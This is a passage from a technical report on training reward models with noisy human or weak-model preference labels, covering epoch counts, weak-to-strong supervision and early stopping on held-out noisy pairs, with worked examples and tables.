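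The pull of a pair with a soft label is y − p. For the correct label it drops from 0.3 to 0.09, and for the flipped one from 0.7 to 0.21. Both lose 70% of their pull, so the flipped label still pulls more than twice as hard as the correct one. Data smoothing weakens training on every pair, whereas early-learning regularization shifted the balance toward the correct labels. If the predictions barely change, less than 3% of the original pull remains after three rounds, so data smoothing works much like gradual early stopping.

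The theory behind the method assumes that β is small enough for the labels to stay almost fixed while the scores of frequently compared options converge. A β of 0.7 is well outside that range. Even under the theory, training has to stop at some point, because if two options have each won some of their comparisons, unlimited training shrinks the margin between them to zero.

The team replaced the human labels on pairs from HH-RLHF with choices sampled from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated that model's scores as the truth. Smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it converged. Some of that stability may come from checkpoint selection, since the team also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint on the validation set at the end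 of each epoch.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not make an ordinary reward model safe to optimize. When the team trained a small language model against the best ordinary checkpoint, the true reward declined within a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising when they used the smoothed reward model. The annotators were simulated and made only random errors, and the team notes that bias in real human preferences may also contribute to overfitting.

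### Evidence that more epochs can be harmless

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets of roughly 18,000 to 100,000 pairs. They continued until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. For a separate analysis they trained for five epochs, and they note in an appendix that accuracy had not fallen significantly even then.

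These models appear to have memorized very little. The team averaged each training pair's reward margin over epochs two to five. Most averages were close to zero, and the margins changed little. A model that had memorized a label would give that pair a large positive margin. The result suggests that extra epochs do little harm when a model is not fitting individual labels. It doesn't contradict Cohere's results, because Cohere's reward models memorized heavily.

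Stopping sooner would probably not have fixed the models' main fault, a preference for long responses. When a model confidently disagreed with a training label, it nearly always scored the longer response higher. Yet the longer response was labeled as better in only 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

Malik and colleagues tested the rule more directly by training reward models for one, two and three epochs. They concluded that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice. For most of the 1,865 prompts in their benchmark, the model has to pick the one good response out of four. They checked the answers with programs, several language models or people, so the scores should reflect accuracy on clean labels better than ordinary held-out accuracy does.

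That makes the finding hard to dismiss, but "can be" is a modest claim. The overall score averages six categories, the smallest with 102 prompts, and has a standard error of roughly one percentage point for a model of typical accuracy. So when three epoch counts are compared, two or three epochs will sometimes score best by chance.

Other teams have trained for more than one epoch without presenting it as a finding. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained reward models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for two epochs on a public preference dataset. *LRHP* (2024) trained for one epoch on 849,000 pairs, then fine-tuned for a specific task for three epochs. A small dataset may well need several epochs because each one contains few updates. With 18,000 pairs and batches of 64, an epoch has about 280 updates.

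### Stopping when the training loss levels off

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use the training loss to decide when to stop, rather than a fixed budget that ignores how training is going. They stop once the loss has changed by less than 10% of its previous value for three steps in a row, or after 256 epochs on the smallest data source.

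The rule was developed for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, where the reward model learns from both demonstrations and preferences. The amount of each kind of data changes during training, so no fixed number of epochs suits every round. The only comparison with fixed epoch counts used a competing method, and the results were mixed. With both preferences and demonstrations, the rule gave the best average score in the lander task but by far the worst in a task with a four-legged robot.

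The rule would need changes to work for a language reward model. In the invented training curve at the start of this report, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.63 over the 1,500 updates of the first epoch, an average drop of less than 0.01% per update. If we ignore random variation between batches, the rule would be satisfied almost immediately.

Comparing losses over longer intervals would fix this, but you still can't tell from a flat loss what the model has learned. If the network is large enough to memorize the dataset, the loss levels off for good only after the model has fitted the wrong labels too. The loss may also pause earlier, after the model learns the shared pattern and before it memorizes individual pairs, and that would be a good time to stop. But the same pause could occur before the model learns a useful feature that takes longer to learn. In simulated robot control, *Listwise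 Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that reward models tended to give better results after 5,000 epochs than after 300.

If the flip rate is known, the level of the loss is more informative than its slope. With uniform flips at 20%, a model that gave every clean label its true probability of 0.8 would have an average loss of 0.50. A training loss clearly below that must involve memorization. In the invented curve, the loss is 0.47 after two epochs, and accuracy on clean labels has already started to fall. The threshold is uncertain for real data. Estimates of the label error rate in HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 39%, which would put the threshold between 0.56 and 0.67.

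### What does the damage in the second epoch

The reports conflict partly because they use different measurements. The InstructGPT team and Zhu and colleagues saw held-out loss rise, while Singhal and colleagues and Malik and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy. As the hundred-votes example showed, loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. A second epoch that tripled every reward margin could have this effect. All of these reports could therefore be correct if the second epoch mostly makes scores overconfident.

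Overconfidence can occur without wrong labels, though they can make it worse. In the table of wins and losses, an option that deserved its single win also gets an unlimited score. Wang and colleagues' reward model overfitted even on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the clearest preferences.

Repeated text is another possible cause, and InstructGPT provides some evidence for it. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. No pair occurred twice, but the model updated on the same responses several times. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one misjudged response also produces several wrong labels, which the model can fit by memorizing that response.

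An experiment could separate these causes by using a large reward model to supply clean labels, as Zhu and colleagues did, and then flipping 20% of them at random. The runs would have the same number of updates and differ only in their data. The table gives the expected change in accuracy on clean, unseen pairs during the second epoch.

| Data | If memorized wrong labels do the damage | If repeated text does the damage |
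|---|---|---|
| Same pairs and same noisy labels in both epochs | Falls | Falls |
| Same pairs, with a fresh random set of flips in the second epoch | Falls less | Falls |
| Same pairs, with clean labels in both epochs | Does not fall | Falls |
| New pairs in the second epoch, equally noisy | Does not fall | Does not fall |

A separate check for overconfidence is to divide all of each checkpoint's reward margins by a single constant, chosen to minimize the loss on a separate set of pairs, and then measure the held-out loss again. This doesn't change how the model ranks responses, so if it brings the loss back to its level after the first epoch, the second epoch only inflated the margins. For example, if the second epoch had tripled every margin, dividing by three would restore the earlier margins.

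The runs must also share a learning-rate schedule. A cosine schedule, which Cohere used in its first stage, lowers the rate over the planned length of training, so a one-epoch run finishes at a low rate, while a two-epoch run is still at about half its peak rate when the first epoch ends. Comparing those two checkpoints would confuse the effect of the schedule with the effect of seeing the data again.

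## Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

The clearest evidence that a model can learn consistent mistakes within one epoch comes from models trained on other models' labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones and kept the true labels aside to measure the results. They wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge.

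### The experiment

The small model is the supervisor and the large one is the student. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained on text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

For reward modeling, the team used a proprietary mixture of the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each conversation had several possible replies, which human labelers compared in pairs.

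The supervisor trained on the human labels for half of the comparisons. It then labeled each pair in the other half with a probability instead of a choice, and the student trained on those probabilities for one epoch. Another model of the student's size was trained on human labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good supervision.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

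PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor picks the preferred reply in 60% of unseen pairs, the ceiling is 70%, and the student reaches 61%. The student has recovered one of the ten percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 10%. A student that reproduced the supervisor's predictions would have a PGR of zero.

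The true labels here come from people, so they also contain noise. Random errors in the test labels would shrink all differences in accuracy by the same factor and leave the PGR about the same. But if most labelers share a bias, a student that learns that bias scores higher. The experiment therefore measures only the mistakes the supervisor adds to those of the people who labeled its training data.

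### Accuracy that peaked within one epoch

On reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. They did much better on 22 language classification datasets, where the largest students often recovered more than half.

When student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the epoch. Burns and colleagues measured the effect of this decline by comparing the final checkpoint with the one most accurate on true labels. On reward modeling, choosing the most accurate checkpoint raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points. On the language tasks, where training ran for two epochs, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final checkpoint and 10 points over the checkpoint that agreed best with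 held-out weak labels. Choosing a checkpoint by weak labels therefore gave roughly a third of the improvement that choosing by true labels did.

These are percentage points of the gap, not of accuracy, so in the example above, raising PGR from 10% to 15% would raise accuracy only from 61% to 61.5%. The figures also combine all pairs of models, including those with no decline, so the loss was larger where the gap was large. But the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck, and the team notes that its best accuracies may be slightly too high.

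Stopping on true labels shows how much a perfect stopping criterion could have gained on the same runs. It isn't a usable method, because the experiment simulates a situation where nobody has true labels, and a developer who had them would probably train on them. A small set of true labels also wouldn't be enough to choose a checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of pairs and differ in accuracy by half a percentage point, about 16,000 labeled pairs are needed for the difference to reach two standard errors.

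For reward modeling, the team compared only the best and final checkpoints. The results show that stopping early could have helped, but not how much of that gain a stopping rule based on weak labels would achieve.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes as a rule

Memorization is a poor explanation for a decline within the first epoch. Every update uses new pairs, so if the wrong labels had nothing in common, their effects on unseen pairs would mostly cancel. The student must be learning a general rule that predicts the supervisor's errors. More data makes such a rule easier to learn, even though it makes memorizing every label harder. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that fitted weak labels with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero.

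The students did copy the supervisor's mistakes. On all three kinds of task, which also included chess puzzles, their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 unseen pairs, the student is right on 61, and the two agree on 81, then they must both be right on 51 and both be wrong on 30, because each pair has only two possible answers. The student has copied 30 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, corrected 10, and made 9 new ones.

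When the student copies the supervisor's mistakes, its agreement with the supervisor on held-out pairs also rises. This would explain why stopping based on weak labels recovered so little of the lost performance on the language tasks.

The team used linear classifiers on a dataset of science questions to test the role of predictable mistakes. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the wrong labels were random, at the same error rate, the student was much more accurate. The team then randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because only the random errors averaged out.

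In another experiment on the language datasets, the team started from true labels and flipped the same number in different places. The location of the errors changed the course of training:

| Wrong labels | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Those that a weak model gets wrong | Often a period of generalization, then imitation of the mistakes |
| Those on the longest inputs | The student fitted the mistakes much sooner |
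| A random selection | Often steady improvement, without fitting the mistakes |

An early checkpoint helps only if the student learns the right answers noticeably faster than it learns the mistakes. When the mistakes depend on input length, which is very easy to detect, the student learns them almost as fast as the right answers. A bias toward long answers differs from this input-length test because it depends on which of two responses is longer, but a reward model can detect that just as easily.

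### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to imitate them. On the language tasks, this trend was strongest where the supervisor was wrong. Total agreement also fell with student size on the reward modeling data. They suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data.

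This is compatible with the finding that accuracy declined most when the gap was large, because the agreement results compare different students after training, while the decline compares one student at different points in training. A large student may copy fewer mistakes than a small one and still copy more at the end of training than it did halfway through. Its accuracy also peaks higher, so it can fall further. Small students may share some of the supervisor's mistakes simply because the same examples are hard for both.

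### The confidence loss

Instead of stopping early, one can change the target so that the student has less reason to copy. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α)w + αh

Here w is the supervisor's probability for an answer, and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The cutoff for rounding varies so that half of each batch becomes 1. The weight α grows from zero over the first fifth of training, while the student is still learning the task. Its final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

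Suppose response A is better, but the supervisor gives it a probability of only 0.3, while the student has already learned to give it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still prefers A. If the student is wrong, the same formula preserves its mistake. Like early-learning regularization, the method relies on the student's early predictions being mostly right.

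With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of checkpoint less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop gained 15 points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. With this loss, students agreed with their supervisors less often, mostly because they copied fewer mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training.

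The best method for reward modeling was to first train the student to predict the text of all the replies in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people preferred. This added about 10 to 20 points of PGR. Combined with stopping training based on true labels, it brought the PGR to roughly 30 to 40%.

### A theorem on when stopping matters

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a small image-like problem in which the need for early stopping depends on the amount of data. Each example has two informative patches, each carrying an easy or a hard feature, and one patch of random noise. The hard feature can have a plus or a minus sign, and both indicate the same class, so a linear supervisor can't use it. On examples with only hard features, the supervisor is right half the time.

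A two-layer student can still learn the hard feature because some examples contain both the easy and hard features. The supervisor uses the easy feature to label those examples correctly, and the student can then apply what it learned about the hard feature to other examples.

When data is scarce, the student fits its training labels mainly by memorizing the noise patches. The theorem covers a student trained until it fits every label. If there are enough examples for the student to learn the hard feature, test error is still low, so early stopping isn't required for success in this regime. Below a certain number of examples, the student keeps a substantial share of the supervisor's errors.

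When data is abundant, the theorem guarantees an early checkpoint at which the student predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and has very low error on new examples. What happens afterward is not part of the proof. In their simulations, Oh and colleagues used a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy:

| Training examples for the student | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | Fits all labels, but ends close to the supervisor's accuracy |
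| 2,000 | Ends above the supervisor's accuracy |
| 20,000 | Nearly perfect early on, then declines with further training |

Their explanation for the decline is the same as for the hundred pairs, that correct labels pull less as the model learns. In this simulation, 40% of examples have only easy features, 30% have both easy and hard features, and 30% have only hard ones. Among 100 examples, the hard feature fills 60 patches with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones. Once the residuals are 0.1 for correct labels and 0.9 for wrong ones, the total pull is 60 × 0.1 = 6 from correct labels and 30 × 0.9 = 27 from wrong ones, and the student starts to unlearn the feature.

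The simulated student trained for up to 10,000 epochs, so the result does not directly model a decline within one epoch. A follow-up on altered pictures of handwritten digits provides weak support because the student's advantage over its supervisor peaked at a medium amount of data but never exceeded about 2.4 points, and results varied by one to four points between runs.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less favorable result for short training. In its framework, training for a few epochs on weak labels does not produce a consistent estimator, meaning one whose error vanishes as the data grows. The two results rest on different assumptions. The student model in Oh and colleagues' work succeeds because its supervisor correctly labels many examples of the hard feature. A supervisor that is biased everywhere the feature appears would not provide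 those correct labels.

### Filtering and relabeling

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, changed the training data in two stages. An 8-billion-parameter supervisor answered each math question ten times, and the team kept the questions on which its answers were most consistent. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter student on those. In the second stage, this student answered the discarded questions, and the team again kept the consistent answers and trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets.

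On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% with ordinary training to 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second. The corresponding PGRs were 7%, 99% and 121%, so the final student did better than one trained on correct answers. The PGRs rose so sharply partly because the whole gap was less than six points.

The second stage exists because filtering also removes hard questions. On a harder dataset, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The student's answers to the discarded questions restored some of that difficulty, but adding them unfiltered did not help and usually lowered accuracy.

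Shi and colleagues worked only on math, where independent attempts rarely reach the same wrong number. Preference labels, however, have only two values, and a supervisor that overrates long responses will do so every time, so checking for consistency would not reveal the bias. Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. On language tasks and chess, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80%.

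### Tests on unfamiliar preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models using public preference datasets. They trained students with 8 billion parameters for three epochs on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion. They tested the students on the dataset they had learned from and on other datasets that covered the same general quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

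They also proposed representation anchoring, which penalizes the student for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model. The table shows accuracy on human labels for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The last column is for a student-sized model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels.

| Tested on | Supervisor | Student, final checkpoint | Student, early stopping | Student, anchoring | Human labels |
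|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 73.5% |

Early stopping based on HelpSteer3 validation data gained 0.8 points on that dataset, which could be chance with 915 test pairs, and 2.3 and 1.5 points on the other two datasets. This is evidence for a usable stopping criterion if the validation labels came from the supervisor, since human labels would be a separate standard for deciding when to stop. Training ran for three epochs, so stopping early may also have prevented memorization, and the gain can't be attributed entirely to less imitation of the supervisor. In the same test with Qwen models, early stopping left the student less accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3.

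The confidence loss had worked well on language tasks, but it was less successful with reward models. Across twelve combinations of dataset and model family, students trained with it fell below their supervisors on the training dataset in five cases, compared with three under ordinary training. This fits the earlier finding that the method helps mainly when the gap between supervisor and student is large. With the Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor, which produced PGRs of over 1,000%. Plain accuracy is a better measure in such cases.

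Weak labels account for only a small part of the failure on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues found that a model trained on human labels from another dataset scored 5.2 points lower, on average, than one trained on human labels from the target dataset. Using weak labels lowered the score by a further 1.2 points with ordinary training and 0.2 with anchoring. A stopping criterion could at best recover part of the loss from weak labels, unless stopping early also helps models trained on human labels transfer to new datasets.

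### How human mistakes differ from a weak model's

A supervisor model gives the same pair the same label every time, so its mistakes are in principle predictable from the text. The small study of repeated comparisons showed that people are less consistent, so their labels also contain mistakes that no model can predict.

The experiment that added random flips to a supervisor's labels is probably the closest analogy to human labeling. If its result carries over, a reward model trained on enough human labels will average out random mistakes and approach the judgment of a typical annotator, including the annotator's biases. Accuracy on clean labels would then peak early only if the model learned those biases more slowly than the real preference. That is plausible for subtle mistakes, such as missing a factual error that takes expertise to spot, but not for a bias toward longer responses.

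Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make imitating a supervisor look harder than it will be when the supervisors are human. Their students had no special practice at predicting a small language model's answers, but language models learn from huge amounts of human text and may represent human judgments well. To test how much this could matter, they made imitation trivial by including the supervisor's label in every prompt. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

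## Stopping by accuracy on held-out noisy preferences

The easiest substitute for clean labels is to set aside some of the noisy pairs and stop training when the model's agreement with their recorded labels starts to fall. This works if the mistakes are random, even though the held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. A model can memorize which training labels are wrong, but that doesn't help it predict which held-out labels are wrong. If the mistakes follow a rule, the model can learn the rule, and its agreement with the held-out labels may then rise while its predictions of the true preferences get worse.

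*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) turned this idea into an algorithm for classifiers. The algorithm randomly splits the noisy dataset into training and validation sets and measures accuracy on the recorded validation labels after every epoch. It stops training by a patience rule and returns the model with the highest validation accuracy. It needs neither clean labels nor an estimate of the flip rate.

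### From noisy accuracy to clean accuracy

Suppose annotators reverse every label with the same probability η, and let e be the model's clean error, the share of unseen pairs on which it scores the worse response higher. The model can disagree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the model is right and the label is flipped, which happens on a share (1 − e)η of pairs, or the model is wrong and the label is correct, which happens on a share e(1 − η). Adding these gives

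noisy error = (1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so noisy error and clean error rise and fall together. Applied to the invented training curve from the start of this report, where the flip rate was 20%, the formula gives the following held-out accuracies:

| Epochs completed | Clean accuracy, unseen pairs | Expected noisy held-out accuracy |
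|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 62.6% |
| 1 | 74% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 72% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 68% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 65% | 59.0% |

Both columns peak after one epoch, but the differences in the noisy column are only 60% as large.

A developer needs the flip rate only to convert noisy accuracy into clean accuracy, and the result depends heavily on the rate assumed. The standard reward model that Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF reached 68.05% accuracy on pairs from the same dataset. Its clean accuracy would be about 86% if annotators flipped 25% of those labels at random, but about 77% if they flipped 17%. The ranking of checkpoints is the same at both flip rates.

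### How many held-out pairs it takes

At η = 0.25, two checkpoints with clean accuracies of 80% and 76% would score 65% and 63% on the noisy labels. With 2,000 held-out pairs, each noisy accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If the checkpoints were evaluated on independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be 1.5 points, so the two-point gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

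But the checkpoints score the same pairs and usually prefer the same response, so only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose they differ on 10% of the pairs, which is 200. The better checkpoint then agrees with the recorded label on about 120 of them and the worse one on about 80. Two equally good checkpoints would each agree on about 100, with a standard error of about 7, so 120 is about 2.8 standard errors above an even split. With clean labels, the better checkpoint would agree on 140, which is about 5.7 standard errors above an even split.

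The next table shows how many held-out pairs are needed for the expected gap to equal two standard errors, again assuming that the checkpoints differ on 10% of pairs.

| Gap in clean accuracy | Clean labels | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 250 | 1,000 | 6,250 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 point | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |

A developer who only wants the better checkpoint can accept less certainty, because the more frequent mistakes lose little accuracy. With 2,000 pairs and 25% of labels flipped, picking the checkpoint with the higher noisy accuracy selects the worse of two about one time in four if their clean accuracies differ by one point, and about one time in 400 if they differ by four.

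Toner and Storkey warn that measuring every epoch on the same validation set makes the errors of the estimates correlated. This correlation helps when ranking checkpoints, because shared errors cancel in the difference between two scores. The winning score is still optimistic because it is partly luck, so a developer who wants to report the final accuracy needs another set of held-out pairs.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfect classifier, if one exists, also has the highest possible noisy accuracy, provided that the noise depends only on the true class and each class keeps its correct label more often than it gets any particular wrong one. The paper also shows that with 1,000 noisy labels, a classifier's true noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points below its measured noisy accuracy, with 99%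 confidence. It concludes that a small noisy set is reliable for choosing models, but this bound is less reassuring than it sounds. At η = 0.25, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 9.6 points of clean accuracy, more than the whole decline in the invented curve. The bound treats each model separately, so it doesn't account for the overlap between checkpoints.

Experiments with images also suggest that the size of the held-out set matters. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) compares held-out sets of 250 to 16,000 examples and reports that larger ones select models more precisely. In *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), stopping on 6,000 held-out images gave test accuracies about 2 to 7 points below those from a competing criterion. The paper attributes this gap to the variance of a small validation set. With 6,000 images, the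 standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.65 points, so variance seems a weak explanation for the larger gaps unless the noise was heavy. Training stopped after only five epochs without improvement, which may have ended some runs too soon.

### When annotators' mistakes depend on the pair

Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving if it doesn't change the most probable label for any input.

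| Noise | What they proved |
|---|---|
| Class-preserving, with the same flip rate everywhere and all wrong labels equally likely | The model with the best noisy accuracy also has the best clean accuracy |
| Any other kind | For some data and some set of models, the two best models differ |
| Any class-preserving noise | If the set contains the best possible classifier, no other model beats it on noisy accuracy |
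| Class-preserving, with a flip rate that varies between inputs and all wrong labels equally likely | The two best models coincide if the models' accuracy is uncorrelated with the flip rate. Otherwise the correlation limits the loss |
| Class-preserving, with the same flip rate everywhere but some wrong labels likelier than others | The loss has an upper limit, which can be large |

Unequally likely wrong labels are not a concern for preference data, because a pair has only one wrong label, and position bias acts much like random flips if the order is random. What remains is a flip rate that varies with the content of the pair. For two labels, the general formula is

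noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)e + 2 Cov(g, ηₓ)

Here ηₓ is the flip rate on pair x, η is its average, and g is 1 on pairs the model judges correctly and 0 on the others. The covariance is negative when the model tends to be right where annotators are reliable, which lowers the noisy error. A constant covariance would shift the whole accuracy curve without moving its peak. A stopping criterion goes wrong when the covariance changes between checkpoints.

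A bias toward long answers can greatly change accuracy on held-out noisy preferences. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse answer is longer and annotators choose it 70% of the time, while in the other 80% they choose the worse answer 10% of the time. One model always picks the better answer. Another picks the longer answer in the first group and the better answer in the second.

| Model | Agreement on the tempting 20% | Agreement on the other 80% | Noisy accuracy | Clean accuracy |
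|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| Shares the length bias | 70% | 90% | 86% | 80% |

The average flip rate is 22%, and if the flips were uniform, the biased model would score about 67%. The covariance term adds 19 points, which raises its score to 86%. Noisy Early Stopping would therefore choose the biased model, and more held-out pairs would make that choice more certain. With 2,000 pairs, the two models differ on 400, and the recorded labels agree with the biased model on 280 of these and with the other model on 120, a gap of eight standard errors.

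Relabeling a small number of pairs could reveal the problem. Only pairs on which the two checkpoints disagree can show which is better, so a developer can draw 50 of those 400 pairs at random and ask careful annotators to judge them. If those annotators are right 90% of the time, they will agree with the perfect model on about 45 of the 50. This only works if they don't share the original annotators' preference for longer responses.

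The example breaks the class-preserving condition, because most labels on the tempting pairs are wrong. Noise that meets the condition can also mislead. Suppose annotators err on only 40% of the tempting pairs, and that between two checkpoints the model's clean accuracy falls by 30 points on those pairs and rises by 5 points on the rest. Overall clean accuracy then changes by 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. To get the change in noisy accuracy, we multiply each group's change by one minus twice its error rate, which is 0.2 for the tempting pairs and 0.8 for the others. The noisy change is 0.2 × (−30) × 0.2 + 0.8 × 5 × 0.8 = +2 points. The later checkpoint scores higher on the held-out labels despite being less accurate, because the noise shrinks the loss on the tempting pairs more than the gain on the rest.

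Labels from a weaker model carry the same risk. This is consistent with the results on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, where using accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training produced small gains.

### Tests on images

Given this theory, Toner and Storkey expected their method to do poorly on most kinds of noise. They tested it on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions, training for 100 to 150 epochs with a patience of 10. Four datasets had symmetric random errors, four had errors that favored certain wrong classes, and two had noise that also varied with the image. They ran each setting three times and compared the method with stopping on clean labels and with training to the end.

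Noisy Early Stopping matched clean-label stopping in 93% of the 60 settings and beat training to the end in 75%. A match only required the two ranges of uncertainty to overlap, which is a lenient standard. The table gives mean test accuracy on clean labels for some of the runs with ordinary cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of the loss used for reward models.

| Dataset and noise rate | Stopping on noisy labels | Stopping on clean labels | No stopping |
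|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80%, symmetric | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60%, symmetric | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 60%, symmetric | 51.9% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40%, similar classes confused | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| EMNIST, errors dependent on the image | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

At noise rates closer to those of preference data, the chosen checkpoint was also near the best. With 20% noise, it was 0.38 points below the peak on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 0.55 points below on CIFAR-10 with confused classes. There were also bad failures, such as on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where one of the other losses averaged 53.9% with noisy labels and 75.1% with clean ones. The noisy result varied enormously between runs.

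An independent comparison on medical images found a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on slides of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with about 10,000 images for validation. With half the labels randomized, ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy at its best epoch, 93.0% at the epoch chosen for its highest noisy validation accuracy, and 52.3% over the last few epochs. With 50% image-dependent noise, the figures were 76.6%, 76.3% and 56.5%. With 20% symmetric noise, the chosen epoch was three points below the best. Selection was less reliable for some training methods designed to resist noise. For one that estimates how labels get corrupted, the chosen epoch was almost 11 points below the best under 50% image-dependent noise.

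Noisy accuracy was a poor guide for decision trees, as the theory says it can be. Toner and Storkey fitted these models, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to 2,000 synthetic examples in three classes, with about 42% of labels shifted to the next class. When they chose the tree's depth by noisy accuracy, its clean accuracy was 18 points below the best available. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch.

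In a problem with three classes, a model can misclassify an example in two ways. If annotators make one of these mistakes more often than the other, noisy accuracy penalizes the two unequally. It can therefore rank two models differently from clean accuracy when one model makes fewer errors of the first type and the other makes fewer of the second. Toner and Storkey proved that this can't happen if all types of error fall until the same epoch and rise afterwards. In a network trained on three handwritten digits, the two types reached their lowest points at epochs 5 and 6, close enough to roughly meet this condition.

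With uniform flips, preference data can't reproduce the decision-tree failure, because each pair has only one wrong label. The equivalent condition for preferences is that errors on tempting pairs and on ordinary pairs reach their minimum at the same checkpoint, and that annotators are mostly right in each group. Noisy and clean accuracy then peak together. Image classifiers seem to meet such a condition, but there is less reason to expect it of a reward model. Length is easier to detect than factual accuracy, so errors on the tempting pairs may start rising while errors elsewhere are still falling.

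The class-preserving condition mattered in practice. On MNIST with errors confined to groups of similar labels, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean labels while the correct label remained the most common, but the results diverged as soon as it no longer was. The condition also assumes that one of the labels is correct. Two equally good responses have no correct label, but if annotators choose between them at random, such pairs add only chance variation to a comparison of checkpoints.

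Toner and Storkey also note that a small dataset may not have enough pairs to hold some out, that a short patience can miss a second peak when the noise rate is low, and that no stopping rule can improve on the best model the training run produces. Holding out 2,000 pairs from a dataset of 18,000, the size of one of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, would leave 11% less data for training the reward model.

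### Accuracy or log loss

The formula for noisy error applies to accuracy but not to log loss. Log loss also depends on the model's confidence, so it may be lowest at a different checkpoint, as in the example of the hundred votes. Suppose η is 0.25 and the model's confidence in every choice is 0.70 at an early checkpoint and 0.95 at a later one.

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Confidence | Held-out log loss | Log loss after rescaling |
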